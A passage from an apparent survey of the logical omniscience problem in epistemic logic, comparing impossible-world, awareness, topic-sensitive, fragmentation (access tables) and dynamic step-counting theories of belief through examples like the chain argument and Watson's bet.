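The impossible worlds that Hintikka admitted in 1975 look possible to an imperfect reasoner but contain a hidden contradiction. He described them with models that the logician Veikko Rantala had devised. As Jago explains these models, the individuals in a world are like balls in an urn, and a verifier and an opponent play a game over each sentence by drawing from it. The opponent draws an individual for "everyone", and the verifier draws one for "someone". The sentence is true if the verifier has a strategy that always wins. In an ordinary world the urn is full at every draw, and the game gives the usual truth values. In an impossible world some individuals disappear between draws.

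Suppose there are only two people, Anna and Ben. Both know Ben, and neither knows Anna. "Someone knows everyone" is then false, because whomever the verifier draws, the opponent can draw Anna. Now suppose Anna disappears from the urn after the second draw. "Everyone knows someone who knows everyone", an example from Jago, takes three draws. Whomever the opponent draws first, the verifier can draw Ben, whom both people know. The opponent then has to draw Ben, who knows himself, so the verifier wins. This sentence is therefore true in this world, even though "Someone knows everyone" is still false. A reasoner who can follow only two draws would never discover that Anna was missing, so the world may be compatible with what that reasoner believes.

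Urn worlds cannot separate the propositions in any of the five test pairs. The pairs contain no quantifiers, so their games involve no draws from the urn, and Rantala proved that every tautology of propositional logic is true in every urn model. Jago also doubts that the number of draws measures competence. A mathematician who has just proved a theorem that takes n draws can evidently handle n draws. According to the model, she then knows every consequence of her knowledge that takes n draws or fewer, including those unrelated to her theorem.

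In 1973, Cresswell suggested another kind of non-standard world, where words like "not" and "and" have unusual meanings. But Jago points out that a first-year student who has learned the truth tables can tell a normal use of "and" from an abnormal one. She could therefore rule out all of Cresswell's worlds, and the theory would imply that she knows every tautology. To avoid this, the theory needs worlds where such words keep their usual meanings and impossible things happen anyway.

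Jago makes this precise by treating truth and falsity separately. At such a world an atomic sentence may be true, false, both or neither, and complex sentences follow these rules:

- ¬φ is true if φ is false, and false if φ is true.
- φ∧ψ is true if both parts are true, and false if at least one part is false.
- φ∨ψ is true if at least one part is true, and false if both parts are false.

Belief is still truth at every compatible world. Levesque's paper of 1984 is among those that Jago lists as following this general approach.

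Under these rules, belief cannot separate the sentences in any of the first three pairs, because both sentences in each pair are true at the same worlds. The order of the conjuncts does not affect whether a conjunction is true. ¬¬p is true exactly when ¬p is false, which is exactly when p is true. Each conditional is true exactly when p is false or q is true. But at a world where p is true and q is neither true nor false, q∨¬q is not true, so p∧(q∨¬q) is not true either. Neither p∧q nor p∧¬q is true there, so (p∧q)∨(p∧¬q) is also not true. An agent for whom this world is open can therefore believe p without believing either longer sentence. An agent who believes either longer sentence must also believe p, because both are true only where p is.

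With these worlds, belief also need not be closed under believed implication. Suppose exactly two worlds are compatible with what an agent believes. At the first, p and q are simply true. At the second, p is both true and false, and q is neither. The agent believes p and p→q, since p→q is true wherever p is false or q is true. It doesn't believe q, because q isn't true at the second world. But it believes "either q, or else p and not p", because q is true at the first world and the contradiction is true at the second. Jago objects that most people who believed this disjunction would notice the contradiction and conclude that q, so the theory has replaced one unrealistic principle with another.

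He therefore adds open worlds, at which each sentence is assigned a truth value regardless of the truth values of its parts. If the agent also has to consider an open world at which only p and p→q are true, it no longer believes the odd disjunction. Open worlds separate all five pairs in both directions. For example, an open world can make p∧q true and q∧p not true, or the reverse.

Jago sets out the objection that open worlds are just lists of sentences under another name. For any collection of worlds compatible with an agent's beliefs, some sentences are true at all of them, and there is a single open world at which exactly those sentences are true. That world could replace the collection without changing what the agent believes, and a list of the sentences could then replace the world. Admitting only worlds that obey chosen rules restores some logic, but Hawke and colleagues object that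 this merely restates the desired logic. There is also an argument that even rules for single obvious steps may bring back full omniscience.

Jago's best reply is that a collection of worlds can represent both what an agent believes and what it has not ruled out. Suppose a world stays open for an agent until the agent can derive an explicit contradiction from the sentences true there. Someone who can take 300 steps of reasoning will rule out some worlds that stay open for someone who can take only 20. A list of each person's beliefs would leave out this difference in what they regard as possible.

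### When the approaches can describe the same agents

Halpern and Pucella compare four approaches: lists of known sentences, awareness, impossible worlds of the open kind, and algorithmic knowledge. The algorithmic approach suits agents limited by computation, such as an adversary in computer security who cannot factor a large number. The agent has an algorithm that returns "Yes", "No" or "?" for a given sentence, and the agent knows φ if the algorithm returns "Yes" for φ. Like the lists, this approach can separate all five pairs, since an algorithm can return "Yes" for p and "?" for ¬¬p.

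In one sense the four approaches are equally expressive. For any finite set of sentences and any consistent description of the facts, each approach has a model in which the description is true and the agent knows exactly those sentences. This is easy to see for the list and the algorithm. In the impossible-worlds model, the agent considers only one world possible, an open world where just the chosen sentences are true. In the awareness model, the agent considers no world possible, so every sentence is trivially true at all the worlds it considers possible, and the awareness set alone determines what it knows.

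Halpern and Pucella show that if models allow an agent to consider no world possible, the only valid principles about knowledge are those that hold of any statements in propositional logic. They then exclude this peculiar case by requiring the agent to consider at least one genuinely possible world. The requirement doesn't affect lists and algorithms, because their definitions of knowledge don't refer to worlds. Awareness and impossible worlds become more restrictive, because everything the agent knows must be true together at some possible world. Such an agent can still know p without knowing ¬¬p, but it can't know both p and the negation of ¬¬p. This seems a sensible limit on how badly someone can misjudge an equivalence, although it is too strict for a person who confidently accepts one formulation and denies the other.

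The requirement also distinguishes awareness from impossible worlds when agents think about their own knowledge. An agent that knows that it knows φ must know φ under the impossible-worlds approach, but not under the awareness approach, because the set of sentences it is aware of can change from world to world. The two approaches agree again if the agent considers every possible world in the model possible, so that whatever it knows is true.

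The difference is larger when the models include probability. Such a model needs at least one world to assign probability to, so it can't have the agent consider none. In awareness models, the probability of a sentence is the total probability of the ordinary worlds at which it is true, so equivalent sentences always have the same probability. An agent may fail to know that two such probabilities are equal, because it isn't aware of the statement that they are, but it can never know that they differ.

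Impossible worlds allow an agent to have different credences in equivalent propositions. The mathematician described earlier has a credence of 0.99 in the Axiom of Choice and 0.95 in the Well-Ordering Theorem, each with its background axioms attached. She has these credences if she assigns a probability of 0.95 to worlds where both statements are true, 0.01 to worlds where neither is, and 0.04 to an impossible world where only the first is. Halpern and Pucella note that this is an advantage only if the probabilities represent the agent's own opinion, since the objective probabilities of two equivalent sentences must be equal. Impossible worlds also allow much more than this example needs. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation can add up to more or less than 1, and the only law of probability left is that each number lies between 0 and 1.

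### Two bounds on a logic of knowledge

Hawke and colleagues ask what an agent must know simply because it knows something else, whatever its intelligence, memory or computing power. They set two bounds on the answer:

- **The lower bound.** The logic of knowledge is not trivial. There are different sentences φ and ψ such that anyone who knows φ knows ψ, as with "Jones and Smith are late" and "Jones is late".
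- **The upper bound.** Knowledge is not closed under entailment. Someone can know the Peano axioms for arithmetic without knowing Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, even if the axioms entail it.

They apply the same bounds to learning. Someone who learns that Jones is an expert lawyer thereby learns that Jones is a lawyer, but someone who learns the axioms doesn't thereby learn every theorem.

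Hintikka's semantics violates the upper bound, while unrestricted lists of sentences and unrestricted open worlds violate the lower one. But the bounds are loose, as Hawke and colleagues acknowledge. Worlds at which sentences can lack a truth value satisfy both, and so does awareness that depends only on atomic sentences. The bounds also don't settle any of the five pairs. A logic whose only rule was that anyone who knows a conjunction knows its parts would satisfy both bounds and still let someone know p∧q without knowing q∧p.

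### Content as intension plus topic

To say more, Hawke and colleagues turn to what sentences are about. They take the content of a sentence to have two components, its intension and its topic. One content includes another if it entails it and its topic covers the other's topic, and whoever knows the first thereby knows the second. Let t(φ) be the topic of φ, and let ⊕ be an operation that merges two topics into one. The order in which topics merge makes no difference, and merging a topic with itself adds nothing. The logical words "not", "and" and "or" contribute no topic of their own:

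- t(¬φ) = t(φ)
- t(φ∧ψ) = t(φ∨ψ) = t(φ)⊕t(ψ)

A topic a is part of a topic b, written a ≤ b, if a⊕b = b. Hawke and colleagues let an agent have several frames of mind, each with its own worlds and its own topic. For an agent with just one frame of mind, whose topic is k, their clause is:

w ⊨ Kφ if and only if t(φ) ≤ k, and φ is true at every world compatible with what the agent knows

Suppose a small child is listening at the fence with Zoe. He knows about hens but has never come across the idea of a dog. Like Zoe, he hears clucking and rules out w3 and w4, but his topic k covers only hens. He knows p, since p is true at both remaining worlds and is about hens. He also knows ¬¬p, which has the same topic and is true at the same worlds. He doesn't know p∧(q∨¬q), because its topic is t(p)⊕t(q)⊕t(q), which reduces to t(p)⊕t(q) and includes dogs. He doesn't know (p∧q)∨(p∧¬q) either, because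 its topic also reduces to t(p)⊕t(q).

In the other two pairs, no one can know one sentence without knowing the other. p∧q, q∧p and each conditional all have the topic t(p)⊕t(q). The child knows none of these sentences. Zoe can think about both animals, so she has access to all of them. Since the members of each pair are true at the same worlds, she must know both or neither.

Hawke and colleagues contrast their theory, which includes a sentence's topic in its content, with one by the philosopher Seth Yalcin. Yalcin's theory also makes belief sensitive to subject matter, but it treats a sentence's content as a set of worlds. Equivalent sentences therefore have the same content, so the theory doesn't separate any of the five pairs. Hawke and colleagues also criticize it because it allows someone to believe that Mary arrived late and dishevelled without believing that she arrived late.

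### The verdicts compared

| Theory | Reordering | Double negation | Contraposition | Added tautology | Case split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hintikka's possible worlds | merges | merges | merges | merges | merges |
| Structured content, with ordered lists | separates | separates | separates | separates | separates |
| Awareness of any set of sentences | separates | separates | separates | separates | separates |
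| Awareness fixed by atomic sentences | merges | merges | merges | separates | separates |
| Urn worlds | merges | merges | merges | merges | merges |
| Worlds where sentences may be true, false, both or neither | merges | merges | merges | separates | separates |
| Open worlds | separates | separates | separates | separates | separates |
| Intension plus topic | merges | merges | merges | separates | separates |

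Topic theories merge the members of each of the first three pairs and separate those of the last two, because only the last two pairs introduce a new subject. This fits the ordinary judgments that a dog and a hen are no different from a hen and a dog, and that one can believe something about hens without believing anything about dogs.

Two other theories give the same row of verdicts as the topic theory but differ from it elsewhere. Awareness fixed by atomic sentences depends on wording, so an agent may be aware of "There is a vixen" and unaware of "There is a female fox", whereas a topic theorist can give both sentences one topic. The theory that uses worlds where sentences can lack a truth value differs over p and the equivalent sentence p∨(q∧¬q), "There is a hen, or else there both is and isn't a dog". On that theory, whoever believes p believes the longer sentence, because the longer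 sentence is true at every such world where p is true. But someone can believe the longer sentence without believing p, because at a world where q is both true and false, the longer sentence can be true when p is not. On the topic theory, anyone who believes the longer sentence believes p, but the child at the fence believes p and can't believe the longer sentence.

The topic theory seems right about the child, and the theory that uses worlds that leave q undecided seems wrong. Hawke and colleagues give a similar example: William III might have known that France would go to war without knowing that France would either go to war or develop a nuclear arsenal. But the theory with undecided worlds does better with agents who have all the concepts they need. Zoe thinks about dogs every day, so she can't believe that there is a hen without believing the case split on the topic theory, but she can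 on the other theory.

Double negation is the most disputed of the columns. Hawke and colleagues accept that, on their theory, anyone who knows that roses are red also knows the result of putting a thousand negations in front of "Roses are red". They borrow Stalnaker's explanation for why someone might hesitate over that sentence, which is that she hasn't worked out what it says. Jago considers a sentence with more negation signs than there are electrons in the universe. Nobody could read it, so nobody could accept it as true, and if knowing something requires accepting the sentence as true, nobody knows it. They disagree about whether knowledge is a relation to a content or partly a relation to a sentence. If it is a relation to a content, the hesitation is no evidence that a theory should separate a sentence from its double negation.

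### Ignorance and grasping

Kubyshkina and Petrolo extend the topic theory to ignorance. (Logicians have extended it to other attitudes too, including intention.) They object to treating ignorance simply as the absence of knowledge. For example, someone who knows that 1+1 is not 3 doesn't know that 1+1 is 3, but it would be odd to call her ignorant of it. So it doesn't follow automatically that ignorance distinguishes equivalent sentences just because knowledge does. They define three forms of ignorance, each with a condition about whether the agent grasps the topic:

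- An agent is **ignorant whether** φ if φ is true at some worlds it considers possible and false at others, or if it doesn't grasp the topic of φ.
- An agent is ignorant of φ as an **unknown truth** if φ is true but false at some world the agent considers possible, or if the agent doesn't grasp the topic of φ.
- An agent has **disbelieving ignorance** of φ if φ is true, the agent grasps its topic, and φ is false at every other world the agent considers possible.

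Failing to grasp a topic is enough for the first two forms but rules out the third. For example, a person who has never heard of Rome can't falsely believe that it isn't the capital of Italy.

Kubyshkina and Petrolo's model of the William III example has two worlds. William considers both possible, and at each of them England can avoid war and nuclear war. He grasps the topic of war with France but not the larger topic that includes nuclear war. He is therefore ignorant of whether the sentence with the added tautology about nuclear war is true, but not of whether the shorter, equivalent sentence is. They add that he might well be able to work out that the tautology holds if someone showed him the formula, but he lacks the means to start such an inquiry himself.

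Kubyshkina and Petrolo also test which forms of logical omniscience survive when restated as claims about ignorance, beginning with ordinary possible-worlds models that have no topics. "If φ entails ψ, an agent that is not ignorant of φ is not ignorant of ψ" fails for all three forms of ignorance. A contradiction is false at every world, so no agent counts as ignorant of it, but it entails every sentence, including those of which the agent is ignorant. "No agent is ignorant of a logical truth" fails for disbelieving ignorance and holds for the other two. "An agent is ignorant of both or neither of two equivalent sentences" holds for all three, and fails only when they add topics to the models. So here too, closure under equivalence is harder to remove than the other forms of omniscience.

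It is unclear how much this establishes, since their definitions of the first two forms count anyone who doesn't grasp a topic as ignorant. They acknowledge that the results may not be surprising. On their definition, an agent can also be ignorant of an "unknown truth" that is false, because failing to grasp the topic is enough. They leave a version that avoids this for later work. They also give a more informative rule for equivalent sentences, on which an agent that grasps the topics of two such sentences is ignorant of both or of neither.

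### Hard equivalences within one topic

That rule is also the most vulnerable part of topic theories, because people often fail to see that two sentences on a familiar topic are equivalent. Hawke and colleagues raise this problem for their own theory. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true and, like other truths of arithmetic, true at every world. Then the conjecture and the sentence "Either Goldbach's conjecture is true or it isn't" are true at the same worlds. They also have the same topic, since "or" and "not" add nothing to a sentence's topic. The theory therefore implies that anyone who knows that the conjecture is either true or false knows that it is true.

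Hawke and colleagues agree that this is implausible. They are willing to say that the content of a complicated propositional tautology is easy to know and that the hard part is recognizing which sentences express it, but they don't think this works for Goldbach's conjecture. They consider denying that the conjecture is part of the content of the disjunction, even though the two have the same topic and are true at the same worlds. They also consider admitting mathematically impossible worlds, at which the disjunction is true and the conjecture is false.

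A variation on the example makes the second repair look unpromising. Suppose the conjecture follows from the Peano axioms, and someone knows the axioms together with the fact that the conjecture is either true or false. The theory implies that she knows the conjecture. Avoiding this by adding worlds would require a world where the axioms are true but one of their logical consequences is not. Similar examples are easy to construct, and Hawke and colleagues fear that accepting all these worlds would bring back contents as fine-grained as sentences. They prefer to say that we can credit someone with knowing a conjunction when she knows its parts in different frames of mind and hasn't yet put them together.

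Topic-based theories may or may not separate the Axiom of Choice from the Well-Ordering Theorem, depending on what topics are. Hawke and colleagues mention one view on which a sentence's topic is the set of objects and properties it mentions. The formal language of set theory has only one non-logical symbol, which stands for membership, so on this view the two statements with their background axioms have the same topic when written in that language. The mathematician then can't believe one without the other. On another view they mention, a topic is more like the situation that makes the sentence true. The statements that 0 is at most 1 and that 1 is at most 2 then have different topics, although both are about the successors of zero and their order. This view might separate Choice from well-ordering, but Hawke and colleagues leave the nature of topics open and call the question of how general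 statements relate to their instances murky.

Even a finer theory of topics would have to explain why a proof changes the mathematician's mind. Before the proof, she understands both statements and can say what each is about. Unlike the child at the fence, who needs a new concept before he can believe the longer sentence about the hen, she has all the concepts but still has to find the steps that lead from one statement to the other.

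## Chains of obvious steps and fragmented belief

Someone who believes that it is sunny and windy also believes that it is windy and sunny. A person who accepted one and doubted the other would seem not to understand "and". But a mathematician can accept the Axiom of Choice and doubt the Well-Ordering Theorem, which is equivalent to it, without misunderstanding either one. A theory of ordinary reasoners should therefore require them to treat obviously equivalent sentences alike, but not all equivalent sentences. This is difficult because a proof that two sentences are equivalent can consist entirely of obvious steps, so requiring reasoners to respect every obvious step can commit them to the whole proof.

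### The chain argument

The philosophers Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, argue that no single assignment of credences can meet this demand. Let q(A) be an agent's credence in sentence A. The agent respects the entailment from A to B if q(A) ≤ q(B). For example, it should not be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Now take a chain of sentences in which each obviously entails the next, and suppose the agent respects every step:

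q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ)

It follows that q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ), even if nobody could see at a glance that A₁ entails Aₙ. If neighbouring sentences are equivalent, the inequalities also hold in the other direction, so q(A₁) = q(Aₙ). The argument relies only on the transitivity of ≤ and doesn't assume that the credences obey the laws of probability.

One of Elga and Rayo's own sentences makes a good example. Let S be "it is sunny" and W "it is windy". The first line below is their sentence, and each later line is an obvious rewriting of the one before it:

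1. ((S∧¬W)∨S) ∧ (¬(W∧S) ∧ ((S∧W)∨W))
2. S ∧ (¬(W∧S) ∧ ((S∧W)∨W))
3. S ∧ (¬(W∧S) ∧ W)
4. S ∧ (W ∧ ¬(W∧S))
5. (S∧W) ∧ ¬(W∧S)
6. (S∧W) ∧ ¬(S∧W)

Line 2 shortens "sunny and not windy, or else sunny" to "sunny", and line 3 shortens "sunny and windy, or else windy" to "windy". The remaining lines only reorder and regroup the terms. The last line is an explicit contradiction, so a sensible agent gives it a credence of 0. If the agent respects all five steps, it must also give the first line a credence of 0 as soon as it reads that line.

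The same holds for yes-or-no belief. An agent that believes the first line but not the last must believe some line but not the next.

A theorist could accept this and let credences differ at some obvious steps. Elga and Rayo think it would then be hard to say what an agent should do. Suppose a pianist must press a key with her left hand and could use her ring finger, which is second from the left and fourth from the right. If her credences can differ between equivalent descriptions, the expected value of using that finger may depend on which description the theorist picks. Learning raises a similar problem. Someone who walks outside on a bright, blustery day may end up with different credences depending on whether the theorist records her evidence as "sunny and windy" or "windy and sunny". Elga and Rayo claim only that a theory with incoherent credences has to solve these problems, not that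 they are insoluble.

### Allowing a small difference at each step

If an agent's credences in obviously equivalent sentences only have to be close, rather than equal, its credences at the two ends of a long chain of such sentences can still be far apart. Suppose credences in neighbouring sentences may differ by at most 0.01. Credences at the two ends of a chain of n steps may then differ by up to 0.01 × n. After 100 steps the permitted difference is 1, so the agent can be certain that the first sentence is true and that the last is false, while being almost equally confident of any two neighbours.

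This avoids omniscience, but it makes the permitted difference in credence depend on the length of the shortest chain, and a short chain may be hard to find. Suppose two mathematical statements are equivalent by a ten-step argument that nobody has discovered. Anyone certain of one would need a credence of at least 0.9 in the other, although no mathematician could give a reason for such confidence. The tolerance is also too generous for obvious equivalences. A person who understands "and" has no reason to be even slightly more confident of "sunny and windy" than of "windy and sunny".

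### The same problem for impossible worlds

Open worlds, at which any sentences can be true together, can represent an agent that misses an equivalence. But if all such worlds are allowed, the agent may be unable to make even the simplest inference. To describe an ordinary reasoner, a theorist would therefore want to exclude the blatantly impossible worlds and keep those whose contradictions are hard to find. Bjerring (2013) proves in *Impossible worlds and logical omniscience* that this cannot be done under certain standard conditions. Attempts to do so describe agents that are either logically omniscient or extremely incompetent.

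The weather example shows roughly why. If line 1 is true at a world and every admissible world respects obvious steps, then line 2 is true there too, and so on down to the open contradiction in line 6. The world is then blatantly impossible, and the theorist must exclude it, along with any other world whose hidden contradiction a chain of obvious steps would expose. If the theorist instead admits worlds that break obvious steps, an agent may consider such a world possible and fail to take a step that any competent person would take.

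Jago has also given a version of this argument. In later work he accepts that some obvious step must fail for any reasoner who is not omniscient, but holds that it is indeterminate which one. This is like saying that a heap of sand stops being a heap at some point as we remove grains, though no particular grain makes the difference.

Jago's proposal bears on an objection that Schwarz raises with his example of the chess player who overlooks a mate in two. On the impossible-worlds account, the player gave some credence to an impossible situation in which his move was safe. Schwarz asks what that situation would be like. It is implausible that the opponent's bishop can't reach the crucial square in it, or that the bishop's arrival there is no threat, since the player would have rejected either suggestion at once. Jago could reply that there is no fact about which step fails. That would explain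 why we can't describe the situation, but not why a player who had all the information didn't use it, which is what Schwarz most wants explained.

### Information available for one question and not another

The chain argument assumes that an agent has a single set of credences that guides everything it does. Stalnaker had already questioned this assumption in his 1991 paper, where he imagines a machine that answers questions. When asked whether 37 and 43 are the prime factors of 1591, the machine multiplies them and quickly says "yes". When asked what the prime factors of 1591 are, it has to search. If it tries the primes in order, it finds 37 on the twelfth division. For a larger number, the search could take years, while the multiplication would still take a moment. He argues that it makes little sense to ask whether the machine has the information about the factors without saying what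 it needs the information for.

The same thing happens with non-mathematical information. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, recall that computer hackers in the early 1980s prized "reverse phone books", which listed telephone numbers in numerical order with a name beside each. An ordinary phone book contained the same listings, but finding a number's owner in it could mean reading hundreds of pages. Human memory has a similar limitation. In Elga and Rayo's example, Jack's neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, Jack replies at once that she is the person in 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he can't remember.

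A belief state is fragmented if it consists of several internally coherent parts, each available only under certain conditions. David Lewis introduced the idea in 1982, and Stalnaker followed him in *Inquiry*. Lewis gave an example from his own life in Princeton. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true, but he never believed the conjunction of all three, because different parts of his beliefs guided him in different situations.

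### Access tables

Elga and Rayo turn this idea into a theory of rational choice. They represent an agent by an access table, which assigns a probability function to each choice condition. A choice condition is a kind of situation in which the agent might have to choose. Each function obeys the laws of probability, but different functions can assign different probabilities to the same proposition.

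Their example is a crossword solver who has to complete a word ending in "MT". The answer is "dreamt". She knows this word and can spell it, and she would say "yes" if someone asked her whether it ends in "MT". But she stares at the blank squares and writes nothing. Let D be the proposition that "dreamt" is an English word with that spelling. Elga and Rayo's table says only that D has a high probability in one row and a low one in the other, so the numbers here are invented:

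| Choice condition | Probability of D |
|---|---|
| Working on the puzzle, with "dreamt" in mind | 0.99 |
| Working on the puzzle, without "dreamt" in mind | 0.02 |

Under Elga and Rayo's fragmented choice rule, an agent should maximize expected utility relative to the probability function for its present condition. Suppose a correct answer scores 10 points, a wrong one −1, and a blank 0. When the solver has "dreamt" in mind, writing DREA has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1 = 9.89 points, so she should write it. When she doesn't have the word in mind, the expected value is 0.02 × 10 − 0.98 × 1 = −0.78, so she should leave the squares blank. For an agent whose table has only one row, this is the ordinary rule of maximizing expected utility.

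It would be wrong to say that the struggling solver doubts that "dreamt" is a word. Elga and Rayo therefore propose that we can credit an agent with a set of beliefs when the behaviour those beliefs predict is similar enough to the behaviour the whole table predicts. They don't define belief by the probabilities in individual rows, because if a high probability in some row were enough, the solver would believe both D and its negation, and if she needed a high probability in every row, she wouldn't believe D.

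The table meets the original demand by spreading logical information across its rows. The functions assign probabilities to sets of ordinary possible worlds, so two equivalent sentences still express a single proposition, but the agent's information about sentences varies, as in Stalnaker's metalinguistic defence. In some possible worlds, people use "and" in such a way that the sentence "it is sunny and windy" is true while "it is sunny" is false. Elga and Rayo require a competent agent to rule out such worlds only for the sentences that it is attending to. When Watson, their ordinary reasoner, attends to "it is sunny" and "it is windy", he must be certain that "and", "or" and "not" work normally on those two sentences. He doesn't need the same certainty about the parts of a long formula when he looks at it as a whole without attending to them.

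This blocks the chain argument. Suppose one row of the table respects the step from A₁ to A₂ and another respects the step from A₂ to A₃:

P₁(A₁) ≤ P₁(A₂) and P₂(A₂) ≤ P₂(A₃)

The two inequalities concern different functions, so they do not imply any relation between P₁(A₁) and P₁(A₃). On Elga and Rayo's account, Frege was competent because his table contained each obvious consequence of his axioms somewhere. He missed the contradiction because no row contained them all until Russell's letter directed his attention to the right one.

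Even this limited requirement is demanding. In an example Elga and Rayo credit to Dogramaci, a player considers a card from a shuffled deck and gives "it's an ace" a probability of 4/52, "it's a heart" 13/52, and "it's the ace of hearts" 1/52. If she has the first two sentences in mind, she must give "it's an ace or a heart" exactly 4/52 + 13/52 − 1/52 = 16/52. Many sensible players would need a moment to work that out. Elga and Rayo accept that their definition of an obvious step is a simplification, and they expect the truth about people to be too messy for a concise mathematical rule.

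### Watson's note and Watson's bet

Elga and Rayo's opening case shows why a theory of choice needs something like access tables. Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson discovers that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within reach. Looking at the note takes a little effort, but Watson may obviously do it. Yet looking is irrational in standard decision theory, because Watson already gives the correct answer a probability of 1 and would gain nothing for his effort. In an access table, his present row can leave the answer uncertain, which makes looking clearly worthwhile.

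In a second case Moriarty's associate offers Watson a bet on the weather sentence in line 1 above. It costs £5 and pays £100 if the sentence is true. If Watson gives the sentence a probability of p, the bet is worth £100p − £5 to him, so he should accept if p is above 0.05. (A tolerance of 0.01 for each of the five steps would limit p to exactly 0.05. It would therefore forbid Watson to see any advantage in the bet, even at first glance.)

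In Elga and Rayo's model, Watson can start with a much higher probability, and he can also stop and think. Suppose he gives the sentence a probability of 0.3, can see what the weather is, and expects a minute's thought to settle whether the sentence is true. Accepting at once is worth £30 − £5 = £25. If he thinks first, he expects to accept only when he would win, which is worth 0.3 × £95 = £28.50. Thinking first is therefore better if it costs him less than £3.50.

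Elga and Rayo treat his thinking as a series of such choices about what to attend to. He first attends to "it is sunny" and "it is not windy", which gives him the information that their conjunction is true exactly when both are. Every row of his table then includes this information. He next attends to that conjunction together with "it is sunny", and sees that "sunny and not windy, or else sunny" is true exactly when it is sunny. After a few more steps, every row gives Moriarty's sentence a probability of 0, and he declines the bet. Elga and Rayo acknowledge that this account threatens a regress, since deciding what to think about also takes thought, and they leave that problem open.

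Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo, “Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience”*, questions why every row has to change. Watson can turn down the bet if his current row contains the new information, and real people often learn something in one setting and fail to use it in another. Egan also doubts that the test of competence is weak enough. Everybody fails the standard theory's test, and he thinks every logically sophisticated person he knows would fail the new one too. He suggests that competence may be a matter of degree.

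### Belief relative to a question

Yalcin and Hoek develop Stalnaker's idea differently. In their theories, an agent believes something relative to a question, and a question is a way of dividing up possible worlds. "Where does Beatrice Ogden live?" groups together the worlds where she lives in the same apartment. "Who lives in 23-H?" groups together the worlds where 23-H has the same occupant. If each person has one apartment and each apartment one occupant, the worlds where Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H form a group in both divisions. Jack can therefore believe the same proposition relative to the first question but not the second. Hoek, unlike Yalcin, makes the question part of what the agent believes.

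This is more systematic than having the theorist choose the conditions, but the theory still needs a rule for when an answer to one question carries over to another. An agent who knows what time it is usually knows whether it is evening. The second question is coarser, since each of its answers combines many answers to the first. We might therefore require answers to carry over to coarser questions. A chain of such steps would be harmless, because it could lead only to still coarser questions and never to a new subject.

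But "Was the number of guests prime?" is related to "How many guests attended?" in the same way. Someone who has counted 113 guests need not believe that the number was prime, although the man who thinks it is 8:30 pm does believe that it is evening. The two cases differ in what people find easy, not in how the questions divide the worlds. So a theory of this kind must also specify which questions an agent has taken up. Mathematics raises a further difficulty, because the answer to "Is 1591 the product of 37 and 43?" is the same in every possible world, and so the question doesn't divide the worlds at all. To represent ignorance of the answer, the theory would need questions about sentences.

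### Counting the steps

Another way to escape the chain argument is to take time into account. In *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Skipper aim to describe agents that are logically competent without being omniscient. On their account, competence concerns what an agent can come to believe by reasoning. If a conclusion follows from its beliefs in one obvious step, the agent can reach it in one step. Chaining a hundred such claims together shows only that the agent can reach a distant conclusion in a hundred steps, which is true of a patient, competent person. It doesn't follow that the agent believes the distant conclusion now.

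A drawback of the dynamic theory is that it places no requirements on what an agent believes before it reasons. An agent can believe that it is sunny and windy without yet believing that it is windy and sunny. We might accept this for the fraction of a second the step takes. But Hawke and colleagues would object that knowing a conjunction already includes knowing its parts, without any inference. A dynamic theory can add rules for such cases, but those rules must not form long chains.

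Steps also differ in difficulty. *The Logic of Fast and Slow Thinking* (2019), by Anthia Solaki, Francesco Berto and Sonja Smets, models an agent with limited time, memory and computing power, and uses psychological experiments to set how much of these resources each rule of inference takes. Given "if there is a hen, there is a dog", people generally find it easier to infer "there is a dog" from "there is a hen" than to infer "there is no hen" from "there is no dog". If, for example, the easier inference takes 2 units and the harder one 5, an agent with 10 units can make five easy inferences or two hard ones.

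Counting steps still understates how hard a proof is to find. With ten possible moves at each stage, there are 10¹⁰ sequences of ten moves. Trying one sequence a second would take more than 300 years, although anyone could check the right one in a minute. An agent that can reach a conclusion in ten steps may therefore never reach it, so the theory needs an account of how the agent chooses its moves. In one attempt at such an account, Elga and Rayo propose that an agent chooses what to think about by expected utility, and they suggest that their model could be adapted to a dynamic theory.

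### What a single fragment contains

Bjerring and Tang argue that an agent with fragmented beliefs is still logically omniscient within each fragment. Suppose that in one fragment an agent knows a first sentence, a hundred conditionals linking each sentence to the next, and the rule that if "A" and "if A, then B" are true, "B" is true. The agent then immediately knows the hundred-and-first sentence, for the same reason that a logician with a single belief state would know every theorem of her formal system. Bjerring and Tang add that two premises and the rules for two logical words are enough to generate extremely complicated conclusions.

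It would be strange if a person trying to prove a theorem, with the axioms and the rules in front of her, had access to only some of them. This counts against denying that the premises and the rules ever occur together in one fragment. Soysal makes the same point about chess players, who don't stop knowing the rules or the position in the middle of a game. Bjerring and Tang also argue that if fragments can be arbitrarily small, there is no guarantee that an agent will draw even a trivial conclusion. That would give up the logical competence that Elga and Rayo set out to explain.

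Another response is that the agent knows the rule in general but doesn't recognize a particular step as an instance of it. This happens to students of logic. Bjerring and Tang reply that people usually miss an instance because they haven't grasped the form of the sentences involved, whereas the agent in their argument understands all the sentences.

Elga and Rayo's best defense is that their agents need only draw conclusions that concern sentences they are attending to. Bjerring and Tang doubt that this restriction is enough. Suppose Watson is attending to S₁ and S₂, infers S₁∧S₂, and has the rule for "and" in mind. The sentence S₂∧(S₁∧S₂) is only slightly longer, and he has all its parts before him. If he now counts as attending to it, the same reasoning applies to the next sentence, and the one after that. Elga and Rayo assume that an agent attends to only finitely many sentences in any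 condition, so the series must stop somewhere. But it presumably stops because Watson runs out of memory or patience, and an access table doesn't represent either.

The remaining case is a student who knows the rule for "and" in full generality. If any row gives the general rule a probability of 1, "and" works normally for all sentences at every world in that row. Elga and Rayo could reply that knowledge of a rule, like Frege's belief in his axioms, belongs to the table as a whole. On this view, the student knows the rule because she can state it and apply it to each example she is given, even though no row contains it in full. This is consistent with their account of belief, but it makes her knowledge less useful than it appears. When she consults the rule to decide a new case, she seems to use the general rule itself.

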